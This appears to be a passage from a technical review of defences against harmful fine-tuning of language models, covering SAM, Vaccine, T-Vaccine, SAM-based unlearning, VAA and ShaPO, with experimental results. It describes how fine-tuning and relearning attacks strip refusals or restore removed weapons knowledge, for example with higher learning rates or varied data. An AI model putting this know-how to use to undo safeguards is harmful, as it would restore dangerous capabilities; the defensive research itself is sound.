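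### An example with two minima

Suppose a model has one weight and its alignment loss has two minima, A and B. Near each minimum, the loss at distance d from it is the loss at the minimum plus ½ × curvature × d².

| | Minimum A | Minimum B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the bottom | 0 | 0.02 |
| Curvature | 100 | 1 |
| Loss at displacement 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.025 |
| Loss at displacement 1 | 50 | 0.52 |

Ordinary training selects minimum A because its loss is lower at the released weights. Min-max training with ρ = 0.1 compares the losses at displacement 0.1 and selects B. A loss of 0.5 means the model gives each token of the refusal a probability of about 0.61 on average, while a loss of 0.025 corresponds to about 0.98. B is slightly less accurate than A at the released weights but keeps most of its accuracy after the weights move. A radius of only about 0.02 is enough to switch the choice from A to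 B.

The second pass makes the algorithm's updates depend on this difference. Suppose the weight is 0.001 away from the bottom of A. The ordinary gradient there is 100 × 0.001 = 0.1, which moves the weight gently towards the minimum. After the perturbation of 0.1, the gradient is 100 × 0.101 = 10.1, so the update is about a hundred times as large and can push the weight across the valley. At the same distance from the bottom of B, the perturbed gradient is only 0.101.

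Training may still not get from A to B. For a bowl-shaped loss, Wen and colleagues prove that SAM with a small enough learning rate ends up bouncing from side to side near the bottom. Their results about falling curvature assume that the minima form a connected surface, along which the weights can drift towards flatter places. If a high ridge separates A from B, the algorithm may never reach B, even though B is better under the objective.

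At a displacement of 1, the loss at B rises to 0.52, slightly more than A's loss at a displacement of 0.1. Training with a radius of 0.1 worked well for small changes, but it did not make the model safe under a change ten times as large.

### When one gradient step misses the worst change

The gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest at the current weights, but the highest loss within the radius may lie in another direction. For example, suppose a model has two weights, x and y, and the loss ½(100x² + y²). At x = 0, y = 0.01, the gradient points entirely along y, the flatter direction. A step of 0.1 that way gives a loss of about 0.006, while a step of 0.1 along x gives about 0.5, more than eighty times the one-step estimate.

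Foret and colleagues trained real networks with one to five gradient steps in the inner maximisation to measure how much the search matters. One step was a good approximation for most of training but became weaker near convergence. On CIFAR-10, the final estimated sharpness was 0.17 with one step and 2.26 with five. The test error was 2.77% in both cases, so the one-step search was good enough for SAM's original purpose. It may not be good enough for security, because an attacker can exploit a damaging direction that the defender's search never found.

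More steps do not always make the training better, though. Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, point out that SAM calculates a gradient at the perturbed weights but applies it to the original ones. They plotted the loss around an image classifier's weights during training and found that the gradient from the perturbed weights pointed closer to the worst nearby region than the ordinary gradient did. It was still often inaccurate, and its quality varied during training. In a two-dimensional simulation, taking a second step made the estimate worse because the gradient at the more distant point was less informative about the original weights. Their method tests the loss in several directions within a plane and moves the weights away from the worst one. It takes only slightly longer than SAM, at 2.43 hours instead of 2.40 for one 200-epoch run.

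The formula for δ* also fails when the gradient is zero, because it divides by ‖g‖. Wen and colleagues prove that under mild conditions this almost never happens. A very small gradient is more of a practical concern. When a model already refuses its training prompts with near certainty, the gradient almost vanishes, and the formula rescales it to length ρ. The direction of δ* can then depend heavily on which examples are in the batch.

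### When fine-tuning leaves the radius

Even a perfect search would only cover changes inside the perturbation set. For images, a limit on the size of the change is part of the problem's definition, and Mądry and colleagues chose their set to reflect visual similarity. Weights have no comparable limit, and Zloczower and colleagues stress that nothing keeps changes within the radius once the weights are public.

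A developer could choose a larger radius, but the straight-line approximation becomes less reliable as ρ grows. Even with a better search, the worst-case loss can be low only if no weights within ρ of the released model would make it comply. If a short fine-tuning run can produce a harmful model, harmful weights lie close by. Training with a larger radius then has to move the released model away from all of them while preserving its ordinary abilities.

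## What does perturbing the hidden embeddings achieve?

Training a model to withstand changes to its hidden embeddings makes its refusals more durable when a small part of the later training data is harmful. The model still becomes less safe as the harmful part grows, and researchers have not shown that shifts in the embeddings cause the model to stop refusing harmful requests.

### Harmful embedding drift

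A model's hidden embeddings are the vectors that each layer calculates for every token and passes to the next layer. *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) measured how much fine-tuning changes them, using the outputs of the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens.

They aligned the pre-trained Llama-2-7B, which lacks Meta's safety training, on 2,000 harmful prompts with safe answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. They then replaced part of the data for SST-2, a task in which the model labels sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, with harmful questions and answers, and fine-tuned the model on the mixture. They gave the alignment prompts to the model as it was before and after fine-tuning, and calculated the L2 distance between the two sets of embeddings.

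This distance, the embedding drift, grew with the harmful share of the data, as did the alignment loss and the harmful score. Accuracy on the film reviews hardly changed, so a provider who tested only the customer's task would not have noticed the problem. Huang and colleagues named the pattern harmful embedding drift.

Some drift is unavoidable, since any change to a layer's weights shifts its output. This drift matters for a defence only if it is the reason refusals fail.

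### Cause or correlation?

The original evidence is a correlation. Drift and harmful score rose together as the harmful share increased. Within a single training run, drift began to rise at about step 1,000 and alignment loss at about step 1,500. We would expect this order if drift caused the damage, but both could also be effects of the same weight changes. Huang and colleagues are inconsistent about the causal claim, calling drift "a probable cause" in the abstract, "the fundamental reason" in the introduction and a conjecture in the analysis.

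Harmful data also raised the harmful score for a reason that has little to do with refusals. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama-2-7B that they had never aligned. After fine-tuning on film reviews alone, it scored 34.2, lower than the aligned model's 48.6, because it had learned to give one-word answers. Asked how to blind someone temporarily, it wrote "blind". When harmful examples made up 1% of the data, its score rose to 65.6 because the examples had taught it to answer in full sentences, and its full answers were harmful.

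Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Anchor*, tested the drift explanation more directly. They trained a model on harmful examples while strictly limiting how far its embeddings could move from those of the aligned model. If harm required a large drift, this limit should have kept the model safe. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed at about 35 while the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Training on a harmless task without the limit moved the embeddings further.

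The amount of drift is therefore a poor guide to safety. Its direction may still matter because, as with changes to the weights, a small shift in a damaging direction can do more harm than a large one elsewhere. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, found support for this in emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow task makes a model behave dangerously outside it. They tracked seven alignment-related directions in the embeddings of four models during LoRA fine-tuning. A harmless run, matched to a dangerous one, also produced substantial drift, but the pattern of change across the seven directions distinguished the two. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) similarly found that changes in behaviour correlated with changes in specific internal directions. These results are also correlations,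 but they link harm to particular kinds of drift, which fits the evidence better than a link to drift in general.

This criticism applies less to Vaccine's training objective than to the explanation offered for it. The objective requires the model to keep refusing under the most damaging shift of a limited size, so it accounts for the direction of the shift, and it does not penalise drift. Huang and colleagues also report that models trained with Vaccine drift less during fine-tuning, but given the experiment by Lu and colleagues, less drift is not good evidence of more safety.

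### How Vaccine works

In an ordinary model, layer l receives the embedding e from the layer below and outputs f_l(e). During Vaccine's training it outputs f_l(e) + ε_l instead, where ε_l is the perturbation for that layer. The next layer receives the shifted embedding and adds a perturbation of its own, so the effects accumulate on the way up. With ε = (ε₁, …, ε_L) for a model with L layers, Vaccine looks for the weights w that minimise

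max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of the average alignment loss with ε added.

One norm bound covers all the layers together. Let g_l be the gradient of the alignment loss with respect to layer l's embedding. The same one-step approximation that SAM applies to weights then gives

ε_l = ρ g_l / ‖(g₁, …, g_L)‖.

The divisor is the length of all the gradients joined into one long vector, so it is the same for every layer. A layer with a longer gradient, where a shift would do more damage, therefore gets a larger perturbation. Suppose a model has two layers with gradients of lengths 3 and 4. Their joint length is 5, so with ρ = 2 the perturbations have lengths 1.2 and 1.6, and joined together they have length 2.

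With a separate bound for each layer, both perturbations would have length 2. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) scales each layer separately when combining Vaccine with Booster, a defence that simulates an attack. In a model with 32 layers, the same ρ then produces a total perturbation √32, or about 5.7, times as long as a single bound across all layers would. Values of ρ may therefore not be comparable between implementations.

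Each training step has two passes, as in SAM, but the first calculates the gradient with respect to every layer's embedding instead of the weights. For the second pass, the developer attaches a forward hook to each layer, a function that runs whenever the layer produces an output and adds ε_l to that output. Because the search never alters the weights, Vaccine does not need SAM's extra copy of them.

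Huang and colleagues trained only LoRA matrices attached to the attention layers. After alignment, they merged these matrices into the model and trained a new set on the user's task. When they instead kept training the same matrices, Vaccine's lead over plain alignment on SST-2 fell from 6.8 points to 3.0.

Vaccine also leaves out the capability loss, so nothing in its objective protects performance on ordinary tasks. It trains only on harmful prompts paired with safe answers.

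### The main experiment

The main results are from 2024 and use Llama-2-7B, now an old model. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned it for 20 epochs on 1,000 samples, mostly from SST-2 with a varying share from BeaverTails. They then tested it on 500 unseen harmful prompts. In the table, "plain alignment" means training on the same safety data without perturbations.

| Harmful share of fine-tuning data | Harmful score, plain alignment | Harmful score, Vaccine | Task accuracy, plain alignment | Task accuracy, Vaccine |
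|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48.6 | 42.4 | 94.2% | 92.6% |
| 1% | 49.8 | 42.2 | 94.4% | 92.6% |
| 5% | 52.6 | 42.8 | 94.8% | 93.0% |
| 10% | 55.2 | 48.2 | 94.4% | 93.8% |
| 20% | 60.0 | 56.6 | 94.2% | 95.0% |

Vaccine's largest advantage is 9.8 points, at 5% harmful data, and it shrinks to 3.4 points at 20%. Huang and colleagues argue that a provider's screening would be more likely to catch data with so many harmful examples. That may be true of a fine-tuning service, but such screening does not help with open weights.

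The model trained with Vaccine already had a harmful score of 43.8 before any user fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 5% harmful data therefore did no measurable damage, and the model meets the strict threshold of Rosati and colleagues, which requires a model to be no more harmful after an attack than before it. But this threshold is easy to meet when the model already gives unsafe answers to more than two in five harmful prompts. The experiment shows that Vaccine preserved weak alignment, but not whether it would preserve strong alignment.

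Much of Vaccine's advantage also has nothing to do with harmful data, since its score was already 6.2 points lower than plain alignment's when the fine-tuning data was clean. As the harmful share rose from zero to 5%, Vaccine's score rose by only 0.4 points, compared with 4.0 for plain alignment, which suggests some resistance. Over the whole range from zero to 20%, however, Vaccine's score rose by 14.2 points and plain alignment's by 11.4, so the perturbations seem to have delayed the damage without reducing the total.

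Larger datasets also weakened the protection. With the harmful share fixed at 5%, Vaccine scored 42.8 after 1,000 samples, 48.6 after 1,500 and 55.4 after 2,500. At the larger sizes it was still about six points better than plain alignment, but it no longer kept the model at its original level. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems that needs several thousand samples and 50 epochs, Vaccine scored 65.0 and plain alignment 68.4. That lead of 3.4 points compares with 11 on news classification.

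Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned at a fairly low learning rate, 0.00001, because higher rates made the harmful data more damaging without improving task accuracy. A provider can choose that rate for its customers, but someone attacking an open model would choose a higher one.

The paper reports no error bars and argues that testing many settings serves the same purpose. With 500 prompts and a score near 50, sampling error alone is about four points in either direction. The 9.8-point difference is probably real, and consistent leads on other tasks and on two other models support it. The 3.4-point difference at 20% could easily be due to chance.

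### Perturbation strength

Huang and colleagues varied the radius ρ with 10% harmful data. The last column gives the alignment loss at the end of fine-tuning.

| ρ | Harmful score | Task accuracy | Alignment loss after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4% | 0.0437 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0% | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4% | 0.0075 |
| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6% | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8% | 0.0071 |
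| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0% | 0.0089 |

Raising the perturbation strength ρ from 0.01 to 10 lowers the harmful score by 10.2 points and accuracy by 5.4 points. Values up to 1 do not improve safety. Akram and colleagues also found that a larger ρ reduced flagged content, although they tested each setting only once, with ten prompts. Li and colleagues warn in their survey that a badly chosen strength can make the defence fail or the training unstable.

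The losses in the last column fit poorly with the theory behind the method. With almost no perturbation (ρ = 0.01), the loss after harmful fine-tuning was 0.0437, which means the model still gave each token of its training answers a probability of about 0.96 on average. It had hardly forgotten them, yet more than half of its answers to new harmful prompts were unsafe. Raising ρ to 1 cut the loss to about a sixth but did not change the harmful score. Between ρ = 2 and ρ = 10, the loss rose while the harmful score fell.

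Min-max training can keep the alignment loss low on the training prompts and still leave the model unsafe on new ones. A larger or more varied set of safety prompts might help more than a better search for perturbations.

### Random noise and the cost of the search

Huang and colleagues replaced the gradient-based perturbation with random Gaussian noise to check whether its direction matters. With a noise variance of 0.005, the harmful score was 56.0 and accuracy fell to 73.8%. Gradient-based perturbation with ρ = 2 did better on both measures, with a harmful score of 49.0 and accuracy of 93.6%. Much stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6% on a task with two possible answers, where guessing would get about half right. That model is probably too damaged to give useful answers, harmful or not.

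No level of noise beat the gradient-based method on both measures. This agrees with the finding that models already tolerate large random changes to their weights, so training with such changes helps them little.

As with SAM, the second pass doubles the training time. On Llama-2-7B, each step took 0.73 seconds instead of 0.37. Memory use rose only from 38.45 to 38.57 gigabytes. The developer needs the extra time and memory only once, during alignment, however many customers fine-tune the model afterwards.

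Huang and colleagues also tried perturbing the embeddings only occasionally. In this comparison, plain alignment scored 59.2 and full Vaccine 50.4. Perturbing them at one step in 100 scored 51.0 and took only 2% longer than plain alignment. Perturbing them at one step in 10,000 still scored 53.2.

That last number is hard to believe. With 2,000 examples, batches of five and 50 epochs, alignment takes 20,000 steps. If this run had the usual length, the published algorithm perturbed the embeddings in only one or two of them, and those steps would have to account for 6.0 of the 8.8 points that Vaccine gained. It's more likely that scores vary by several points from run to run, in which case some of Vaccine's smaller advantages may be luck.

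### T-Vaccine: choosing which layers to perturb

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2024), including Vaccine's first author, Tiansheng Huang, tested in *Targeted Vaccine* whether every layer needs a perturbation. They perturbed only the first few layers of Llama-2-7B, then gradually added more. The harmful score was lowest, at 14.6, with about 20 of the 32 layers perturbed, and rose to 23.75 with all 32.

Liu and colleagues describe Vaccine's perturbation as uniform, but it is uniform only in that it reaches every layer. The layers share one bound, so some already receive a larger perturbation than others. How much each layer receives depends on the gradient for safe answers. Liu and colleagues looked instead at the gradient for harmful answers and found that it was small in the last ten layers, which also seemed to gain nothing from perturbation.

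Their method, T-Vaccine, uses this gradient to choose layers. It needs a second dataset, of harmful prompts with harmful answers, for which they used 200 examples. The score of layer l is the length of the gradient of the prediction loss on this data with respect to the layer's embedding:

s_l = ‖∇L_harmful(e_l)‖, and p_l = s_l / (s₁ + … + s_L).

The second formula turns the scores into sampling probabilities. A layer with three times the score of another is three times as likely to be picked in a single draw. T-Vaccine recalculates these probabilities every 200 steps because the gradients change during training.

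At each step, the method randomly selects eight layers and freezes the rest. It then makes Vaccine's two passes, but perturbs only the selected layers and updates only their trainable weights. The perturbations share a single norm bound. Every layer has some chance of being selected, so the developer doesn't have to make a permanent choice about which layers matter for safety.

Freezing the other layers saves memory because the software must store intermediate results, gradients and optimiser records only for the layers it updates. Peak memory on Llama-2-7B fell from 34.25 to 23.45 gigabytes, low enough to fit on a 24-gigabyte consumer graphics card.

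### What T-Vaccine achieved

Liu and colleagues repeated the SST-2 experiment with 1,000 samples and harmful shares of up to 40%. The table gives harmful scores.

| Harmful share | Plain alignment | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 5% | 14.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 10% | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| 40% | 79.2 | 59.9 | 48.3 |

T-Vaccine scored lower than Vaccine at every share of harmful data, by 8.2 points on average. Its task accuracy averaged 92.0%, compared with 91.6% for Vaccine and 94.4% for plain alignment. With 10% harmful data, T-Vaccine also had better (lower) scores than Vaccine on news classification (9.6 against 27.5) and GSM8K (18.0 against 34.3).

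These results are a better test of embedding perturbation than the original ones because the models started out much safer. Vaccine looks stronger here, leading plain alignment by 26 points at 20% harmful data. But neither Vaccine nor T-Vaccine keeps the model safe as the share of harmful data grows. At 40% harmful data, the T-Vaccine model gave unsafe answers to almost half the prompts.

With 5% harmful data, plain alignment, the baseline in both papers, had a harmful score of 52.6 in the original experiment and 14.4 in this one. Liu and colleagues used an enriched version of the BeaverTails data, larger batches and 20 epochs of alignment instead of 50. Together, these changes appear to have lowered the harmful score by about 38 points, nearly four times as much as perturbation did in the original, though the experiment doesn't show how much each one contributed.

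Models that were already robust had little room to improve. After fine-tuning with 10% harmful data, Qwen2-7B scored 2.6 with plain alignment, 2.7 with Vaccine and 2.4 with T-Vaccine. The differences were large on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, which scored 68.3 with plain alignment, 34.1 with Vaccine and 25.6 with T-Vaccine.

In the ablations, T-Vaccine needs to sample enough layers, but beyond that the number makes little difference. Sampling five layers gave a harmful score of 20.4. Sampling between eight and 17 gave scores between 14.2 and 15.8, while memory use rose from 23.45 to 29.97 gigabytes. Scoring the layers with 600 harmful examples gave a slightly worse harmful score than using 100 (16.4 against 14.0). Liu and colleagues suspect that larger datasets make the layer scores less accurate.

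Random variation is a simpler explanation. As ρ increased from 4 to 5 to 6, the harmful score fell from 19.8 to 10.6, then rose to 16.6. The theory doesn't predict this drop and rise. If the score can move by nine points for no apparent reason, small differences between settings mean little, and even the 8.8-point lead over Vaccine at 10% harmful data is unconvincing by itself. The lead is credible mainly because it recurs with other proportions of harmful data and on other tasks.

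The reason for T-Vaccine's lead is less clear, because it both perturbs fewer layers and trains fewer layers at each step. Liu and colleagues did not test sampled freezing without perturbation, or compare their gradient scores with choosing layers at random. Perturbing just the first 20 or so layers produced a score of 14.6, about the same as the full method's 15.0. The safety benefit of using gradient scores is therefore not well established, although the memory saving is.

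### Tests by other teams

Lu and colleagues tested Vaccine, with its recommended settings, on the newer Llama-3.1-8B, using four tasks in which harmful examples made up a tenth of the data. Compared with undefended fine-tuning, Vaccine lowered the average harmful score from 70.7 to 62.5 and average task accuracy from 78.1% to 73.3%. The drop of about eight points in harmful score is close to what Huang and colleagues originally found, but the model still answered most harmful prompts unsafely.

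Hossain and colleagues replicated one of T-Vaccine's main results while building TamperBench. They aligned Llama-2-7B with T-Vaccine and fine-tuned it on data that was 10% harmful. The model gave harmful answers to 7% of prompts, where Liu and colleagues had reported 14.97%, and reached 91.2% accuracy on the task, close to the original 92.4%. This confirms that the published method works in its original setting, but the replication is not fully independent because most of its code came from the original authors. The harmful score was about half the reported value, which is another sign of how much these results vary.

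The same team then applied T-Vaccine, with its default settings, to two versions of Llama-3-8B. The models' scores on MMLU-Pro fell from about 40% to about 8%, below the 10% expected from guessing among ten options. The instruction-tuned version usually copied one of the worked examples in the prompt, stopped before giving an answer or answered wrongly. Without the examples, it scored 7% and refused many of the harmless exam questions. Both versions still complied with harmful requests after deliberate attacks.

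A plausible reason for this collapse is that T-Vaccine, like Vaccine, has no capability loss and trains only on safe answers to harmful prompts. Perturbation may not be the cause. Hossain and colleagues saw a similar collapse after ordinary training on the data mix of a different defence, even though that mix included harmless instructions. The problem could not have shown up in the accuracy figures in the Vaccine and T-Vaccine papers, because those figures come from models that had just been fine-tuned on the task being tested.

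## What does perturbing the weights achieve?

Training a model to withstand weight changes makes short fine-tuning attacks less effective but rarely stops them. It is the most direct form of min-max alignment training, because fine-tuning changes the weights. The most detailed evidence bears only indirectly on refusals, because it comes from unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge.

### Applying SAM to unlearning

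Attackers try to reverse unlearning with a relearning attack, in which they fine-tune the model on a few examples of the lost material.

Fan and colleagues start from two datasets, a forget set of material to remove and a retain set of ordinary text. They look for the weights θ that minimise

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L_forget(θ + δ), plus λ L_retain(θ).

The forget loss is low when the model gives the forget set a low probability. The main version uses negative preference optimisation (NPO), which treats every forget example as an answer the model should avoid.

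The perturbation set is a ball around all the weights, normally with a radius of 0.01. The perturbation applies only to the forget loss, which makes sense because an attacker wants the dangerous knowledge back but has no reason to damage the model's ordinary abilities. Because only the forget loss needs SAM's second pass, each training step takes three gradient calculations instead of two.

Fan and colleagues compared SAM with four other ways of smoothing the forget loss:

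- Randomised smoothing averages the loss over random Gaussian changes to the weights, with three samples per step.
- A gradient penalty adds the length of the gradient to the loss.
- Curvature regularisation penalises how much the gradient changes after a small step in its own direction.
- Weight averaging takes the mean of weights saved at intervals late in training.

### How well the knowledge stayed hidden

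The main test used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model, and the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25% accuracy. The attacks fine-tuned the model on 20 to 60 examples from the forget set, and the results are averages over five random draws. The table shows accuracy on the WMDP questions, where lower is safer, and on MMLU, where higher is better.

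| Method | MMLU | WMDP, before attack | 20 examples, 1 epoch | 60 examples, 1 epoch | 20 examples, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone | 44% | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| + SAM | 42% | 26% | 30% | 55% | 41% |
| + randomised smoothing | 41% | 26% | 35% | 59% | 58% |
| + curvature regularisation | 43% | 25% | 38% | 57% | 48% |
| + gradient penalty | 45% | 27% | 39% | 57% | 57% |
| + weight averaging | 46% | 26% | 31% | 60% | 57% |

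SAM gave the lowest WMDP accuracy under all three attacks and lowered the MMLU score by two points. An attacker can avoid much of this protection by using more varied data. The last two attacks both use 60 examples in total, counting repeats. SAM cut the recovered accuracy by 22 points when the attacker repeated the same 20 examples, but by only eight when all 60 were different.

Randomised smoothing matched SAM at 50% after one epoch on 40 examples, which is better than its aim might suggest, but it was 17 points worse after three epochs on 20 examples. That gap fits the earlier finding that random directions give little information about the path that training takes.

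The gap between SAM and the gradient penalty is harder to explain, because the two have the same objective to a first approximation. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) also gives this objective for NPO with SAM. SAM may benefit from higher-order effects that the approximation leaves out. The gap may also come from a difference in strength, since Fan and colleagues searched penalty weights between 1 and 10, far above the ρ of 0.01 they used for SAM. Their comparison cannot separate these two explanations.

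SAM also helped two other unlearning methods. With GradDiff, which directly raises the prediction loss on the forget set, SAM lowered accuracy after three epochs of relearning from 64% to 47%. With RMU, which scrambles the model's internal signals on dangerous text, SAM lowered it only from 64% to 59%. RMU changes just three of the model's 32 layers, while an attacker can change all of them. Perturbing layers 1 to 7, rather than only the three RMU trains, made the model more robust. RMU kept MMLU accuracy at 57%, so most of the loss of ordinary ability in the table comes from NPO, not SAM.

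### Copyrighted text and the choice of radius

The benefit was smaller on MUSE, a test of whether models can forget copyrighted text. One model had to forget BBC news articles and another the Harry Potter books. After unlearning, neither reproduced any of the text word for word. A relearning attack then raised the verbatim memory score on the news articles to 56.6 without SAM and 51.5 with it, close to the original model's 58.3. On the books, the scores rose to 67.5 without SAM and 58.4 with it, compared with 99.6 for the original model.

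SAM did not worsen the models' knowledge of the text they were meant to keep. On the books, unlearning without SAM cut the score for this knowledge from 67.0 to 34.7, and unlearning with SAM cut it to 35.5.

Fan and colleagues also varied the radius on the books. At ρ = 0.001, the verbatim score after the attack was 70.9, slightly worse than without SAM. At ρ = 0.1 it fell to 53.0, but the larger perturbation also damaged knowledge that the model was supposed to keep, and the score for that knowledge dropped to 23.9. They say that a large radius prevents the model from forgetting properly, but their results don't show this, since both measures of forgotten material were zero before the attack at every radius.

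Later papers suggest that the benefit is real but depends on the unlearning method and the attack. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) tested an adaptive version of SAM on image classifiers. Under a mild relearning attack, adaptive SAM reduced the recovered accuracy from 13.1 to 8.3 points for one unlearning method, but only from 8.6 to 8.5 for another. Under one stronger attack, it slightly increased the recovered accuracy. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that SAM-based unlearning deteriorates significantly under stronger relearning attacks. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) adapted the idea to erase hallucinations from models that process both images and text.

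### From removed knowledge to refusals

The algorithm can also be applied to refusals, since nothing in it is specific to knowledge. A developer can replace the forget loss with the refusal loss, or keep the forget loss and use harmful answers as the material to forget. Zloczower and colleagues did the second, using harmful answers from BeaverTails as the forget set and safe answers and ordinary instructions for the retain objective.

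A search that uses harmful answers looks for weight changes that make those answers more likely, so it resembles a real attack more closely than a search that uses the refusal loss.

Unlearning, however, only requires that the model fail to give the right answer, whatever it writes instead. In sample outputs from Fan and colleagues, the model trained with SAM answered biology questions by repeating the letter "n". A chat model should give a coherent refusal, which the forget loss does not teach. In the adapted version, the model has to learn this from the safe answers in the retain objective.

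The relearning results suggest that unlearning is closer to refusal training than its name implies. Refusal training leaves knowledge in place and only changes whether the model will share it. Unlearning is supposed to remove the knowledge, yet sixty examples restored most of the accuracy the model had lost, and so few examples are unlikely to teach it a whole field of biology. Much of the knowledge was probably still in the weights, and unlearning had made it hard to reach.

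Unlearning and refusal training also have a similar weakness in the first few tokens of an answer. Fan and colleagues attacked the unlearned models with prompts optimised to recover the lost knowledge. Plain NPO, which had hardly changed the model's predictions for the first tokens, failed badly. SAM changed those predictions more, and the prompts recovered nothing measurable. The known weakness in refusal training is that a model that starts its answer by complying will often continue.

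Given these similarities, it is reasonable to expect SAM to strengthen refusals, but we can't infer by how much from its effect on WMDP, because that multiple-choice test measures whether a model knows an answer, while refusal tests measure whether it will write one. The adapted method's protection weakened in the longer attacks by Zloczower and colleagues.

### VAA: which refusals fail first

Ordinary alignment training minimises the average loss over all safety examples, so a model can do well on average while learning some of them poorly. In *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2025) asked whether the same examples tend to fail whenever someone fine-tunes the model.

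They aligned a model, then repeatedly tested it on its alignment prompts while fine-tuning it. For each prompt that the model had answered safely before fine-tuning, they counted how often it now gave a harmful answer. They called an example forgotten if this happened at least once.

Adding harmful examples to film-review data roughly doubled forgetting, but many of the same examples were forgotten whether the harmful share was zero, 10% or 20%. The forgotten examples also overlapped substantially between fine-tuning on film reviews, news and maths problems. They were a minority of the alignment data, and the loss on them rose faster when the weights moved. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the larger group of examples dominating the gradient, which leaves the smaller group less firmly learned.

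A developer cannot know what data a future user will choose, so Chen and colleagues fine-tune a trial copy of the aligned model on Alpaca with 10% harmful data mixed in. The examples this copy forgets form the vulnerable group, and the rest form the invulnerable group.

They then align the model again with VAA, which gives more training to whichever group is doing worse. Each step works as follows:

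1. Pick one of the two groups at random, using the current sampling probabilities, and draw a batch from it.
2. Calculate SAM's perturbation ε from the loss on this batch, with radius α.
3. Calculate f = (1 − λ)L(θ) + λL(θ + ε), and update the weights to reduce it.
4. If the group's probability was q, multiply it by exp(ηf/q), where η is a step size. Then rescale both probabilities so that they add up to 1.

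Suppose both groups start with a probability of 0.5 and η is 0.1. If the vulnerable group has f = 0.8, drawing it raises its probability to 0.54. Drawing the other group, with f = 0.2, would raise that group's probability only to 0.51. Dividing by q compensates for low-probability groups being drawn less often, which gives their probabilities fewer chances to rise.

VAA perturbs all the weights, in a direction that depends on the group. It derives this direction from the loss on safe answers, whereas Antibody and AntiDote derive theirs from simulated or generated attacks. VAA increases λ from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns to refuse and then to keep refusing under perturbation.

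VAA needs on average 1.5 times as much gradient computation as ordinary alignment, compared with 2 times for Vaccine, because VAA perturbs few batches early on and all of them by the end. The 1.5 figure excludes the trial run that sorts the examples.

### What VAA achieved

Chen and colleagues aligned a seven-billion-parameter Llama model on 2,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned all its weights, mostly on 1,000 samples per task. The table gives harmful scores.

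| Fine-tuning task and harmful share | Plain alignment | Vaccine | VAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 0% | 23.1 | 21.3 | 12.4 |
| Film reviews, 10% | 32.9 | 27.7 | 20.0 |
| Film reviews, 20% | 38.8 | 36.7 | 25.3 |
| News, 10% | 33.1 | 30.3 | 21.1 |
| GSM8K maths, 10% | 41.6 | 34.7 | 31.1 |
| AlpacaEval instructions, 10% | 30.5 | 32.5 | 27.1 |

VAA had the lowest score in every row. It scored about 12 points below plain alignment on film reviews and news, but only 3.4 points below it on AlpacaEval, whose general instructions are closest to what people ask a chat model.

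On film reviews, most of VAA's lead over plain alignment was present even with clean data. VAA was 10.8 points ahead with no harmful examples and 13.5 points ahead when they made up 20% of the data. Lower scores are safer, and over that range they rose by 13.0 points for VAA and 15.7 for plain alignment. VAA thus produced a safer model with or without harmful examples, but those examples did nearly as much additional damage to it as to plain alignment.

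The ablations help separate the effect of perturbing the weights from that of grouping the examples. With film reviews and 10% harmful data, plain alignment scored 32.9 (lower is better). VAA without groups scored 26.4, and adding the groups lowered the score to 20.0. Randomly swapping a tenth of the examples between the groups raised it only to 21.1, so the sorting does not have to be precise.

Simply giving the vulnerable examples more weight did not work. Training only on them gave a score of 29.3, and sampling each group in inverse proportion to its size gave 28.6, both worse than leaving the groups out. If these differences are not due to chance, the benefit comes from adjusting the balance during training.

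The vulnerable examples also seem to overlap across models. Chen and colleagues reused the groups they had found with Llama to align Qwen2.5-7B. After five epochs of fine-tuning, VAA scored 22.1, compared with 33.1 for plain alignment and 29.5 for Vaccine.

The tests give little evidence about ordinary ability. Average task accuracy was 56.8% with VAA and 56.2% with plain alignment, but the models had just been fine-tuned on those tasks. Like Vaccine, VAA has no loss term for preserving capability. When Zloczower and colleagues applied it to Zephyr-7B-beta, the model averaged 0.425 on four general tests before any attack, against 0.664 without the defence. The defended model later resisted long attacks unusually well, but it had already lost much of its usefulness.

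### ShaPO: perturbing only the safety-critical weights

VAA perturbs every weight, although only some may matter for safety. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) argues that smoothing the loss in every direction restricts parts of the model that have nothing to do with safety. Its method, ShaPO, perturbs only a small set of weights.

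To find these weights, ShaPO trains a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the model's final-layer embedding whether an answer is safe. The probe gives a direction p in embedding space. Each neuron writes to the embeddings along its own direction, called its value vector v_j. ShaPO scores neuron j by |⟨v_j, p⟩|, the size of the inner product, and selects the top 1%. In a preliminary test, perturbing fewer than 0.5% of the neurons, chosen this way, accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the alignment loss. Perturbing random sets of the same size accounted for much less.

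ShaPO then calculates the perturbation as SAM does, but uses only the gradient with respect to the selected weights. The perturbation set is therefore a ball in those weights, although the update that follows can change every weight. ShaPO makes such an update once every five steps and trains normally in between.

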